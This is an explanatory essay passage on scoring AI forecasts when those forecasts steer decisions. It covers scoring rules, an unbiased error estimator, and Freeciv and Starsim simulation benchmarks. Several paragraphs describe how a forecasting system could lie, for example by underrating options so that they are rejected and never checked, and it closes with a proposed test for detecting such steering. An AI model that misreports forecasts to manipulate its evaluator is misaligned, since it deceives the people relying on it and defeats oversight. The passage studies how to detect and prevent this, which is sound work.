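Even when a right answer exists, the system may have no reason to report it. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents lies under every decision rule, even if every option always has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the hospital's new treatment works 97% of the time and its old one works half the time. The hospital gives the new treatment to 95% of patients if the system forecasts a success rate of at least 99% for it, and to 5% otherwise. An honest system expects a Brier score of about 0.24, while one that reports 99% expects about 0.04, which is better because lower scores are better. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by making the score depend on how likely the chosen option was to be selected.

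Boeken and colleagues avoid it by estimating the forecast's squared error, (r − p)², directly. This leaves out the uncertainty term, p(1 − p), which makes predictable options attractive. The evaluator doesn't know p, but it can estimate the error from repeated outcomes. If an option has n outcomes, of which a share f are successes, the estimate is

(f − r)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The first term is too large on average, because the observed frequency differs from the true chance by luck even when the forecast is perfect. The average excess is p(1 − p)/n. The second term has the same average, so subtracting it makes the estimate right on average for any n of at least 2. If one of the company's ten test projects fails after forecasts of 40%, the estimated squared error is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. If the real risk is 10%, the average over many such tests would be 0.09, the square of the 30-point error.

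An honest forecast has an average estimated error of zero, no matter how unpredictable the outcome is. The hospital's system therefore gains nothing by getting the new treatment adopted, and it loses a little by reporting 99% instead of 97%. But the method ensures honesty only for the options that the evaluator takes. A system that gives the heart drug a false 20% and the asthma drug an honest 25% has the same expected error of zero as an honest system, because the fund never runs the heart trial.

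The evaluator can penalize false forecasts without knowing each option's chance of being chosen, as long as every option has some chance, as in Chen and colleagues' approach. This helps because dividing the scores by those chances would require estimating the inverse of an unknown probability, and Boeken and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone can do that without bias. However, the penalty may be small. The estimated error is an average over all 810 projects that the company runs, and only ten of them come from the cancelled group. The false forecasts of 40% would add only about 0.001 to that average, which a system whose owner has a competing product might accept.

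Subtracting the uncertainty also removes the reward for knowledge. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of drugs with 90% and 10% chances of success, a system that forecasts 50% for every drug scores as well as one that forecasts each drug's true chance, just as it would on a calibration test. The evaluator could avoid this by pooling only drugs with the same chance of success, but it would have to know which drugs those were. The method also needs at least two outcomes for each option, so it cannot score a forecast about a single treaty or merger.

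### Worlds that can be replayed

In a computer simulation, an evaluator can take every option and see what happens. In Freeciv tests published in June 2026, Lee and colleagues changed saved games, for example by switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether conditional wording alone made a model's forecasts worse. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when they added a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a real change, a switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The real change, not the wording, seems to have caused the worse score, though they describe these tests as demonstrations, not a full benchmark.

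In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger study, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*. They replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from turn 60, with different random events each time. The share of replays in which something happens estimates its true probability, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The researchers can therefore score a forecast by its squared difference from this estimate instead of comparing it with a single outcome. They tested 24 models, most with little time to reason, so the results probably understate what the best systems can do.

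In one test, models made a forecast, were told a true fact about what happened later in the game, and forecast again. When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than 5 points, the models moved it in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, their new forecasts were no better than their old ones. Their mean squared error was 0.119. Using the base rate from other games and ignoring the new fact would have scored 0.064, and no model beat that.

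Much of this failure had little to do with conditions, since no model beat the base rate on ordinary Freeciv questions with mid-range probabilities either. The test also used facts that occurred naturally in some replays, so the right answers were conditional probabilities, not the effects of an action.

To test forecasts of the effects of actions, the November study used Starsim, an epidemic simulator. The models read a report about an outbreak in a simulated region of 5,000 people and forecast the number of new infections with no vaccine and with 25%, 50% or 90% of the population vaccinated. All 23 models with complete answers forecast the vaccinated outbreaks better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, so they could tell that it would reduce infections. More capable models generally did better. Without the vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that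 used only the information in the report.

Some of these findings carry over to real events. In the long-range Freeciv forecasts, the true value exceeded the models' 75th percentile about 56% of the time, rather than the 25% expected from calibrated forecasts. Lee and colleagues found that models also set upper limits too low when forecasting historical measles cases in the United States. Models that did well in the simulations also tended to do well in Metaculus' FutureEval, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Much of that correlation may reflect general capability. After the researchers adjusted for it, the remaining correlation was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

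Alexander suggests that even if the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both. That is possible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow scripts, while a drug company's rivals adapt to what it does. Being good at predicting how a change of government affects a simulated treasury may have little to do with being good at predicting how monitors affect a clinical trial.

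Replayable worlds may be more useful for testing whether a system steers its evaluator. A researcher could let the system's forecasts decide which branch of a game to play, score the system only on that branch, and then play the others without telling it. If its forecasts were consistently less accurate for the rejected branches than for the chosen one, and wrong in the direction that led to rejection, that would suggest it had learned to steer. Honest mistakes can produce the same pattern, because an evaluator is more likely to reject options that the system has underrated, so the researcher would need to compare the system with a copy trained on every branch. Even if the test found no steering, the result might not apply to real decisions, since a system can easily tell a report on a game from a question about a drug trial.
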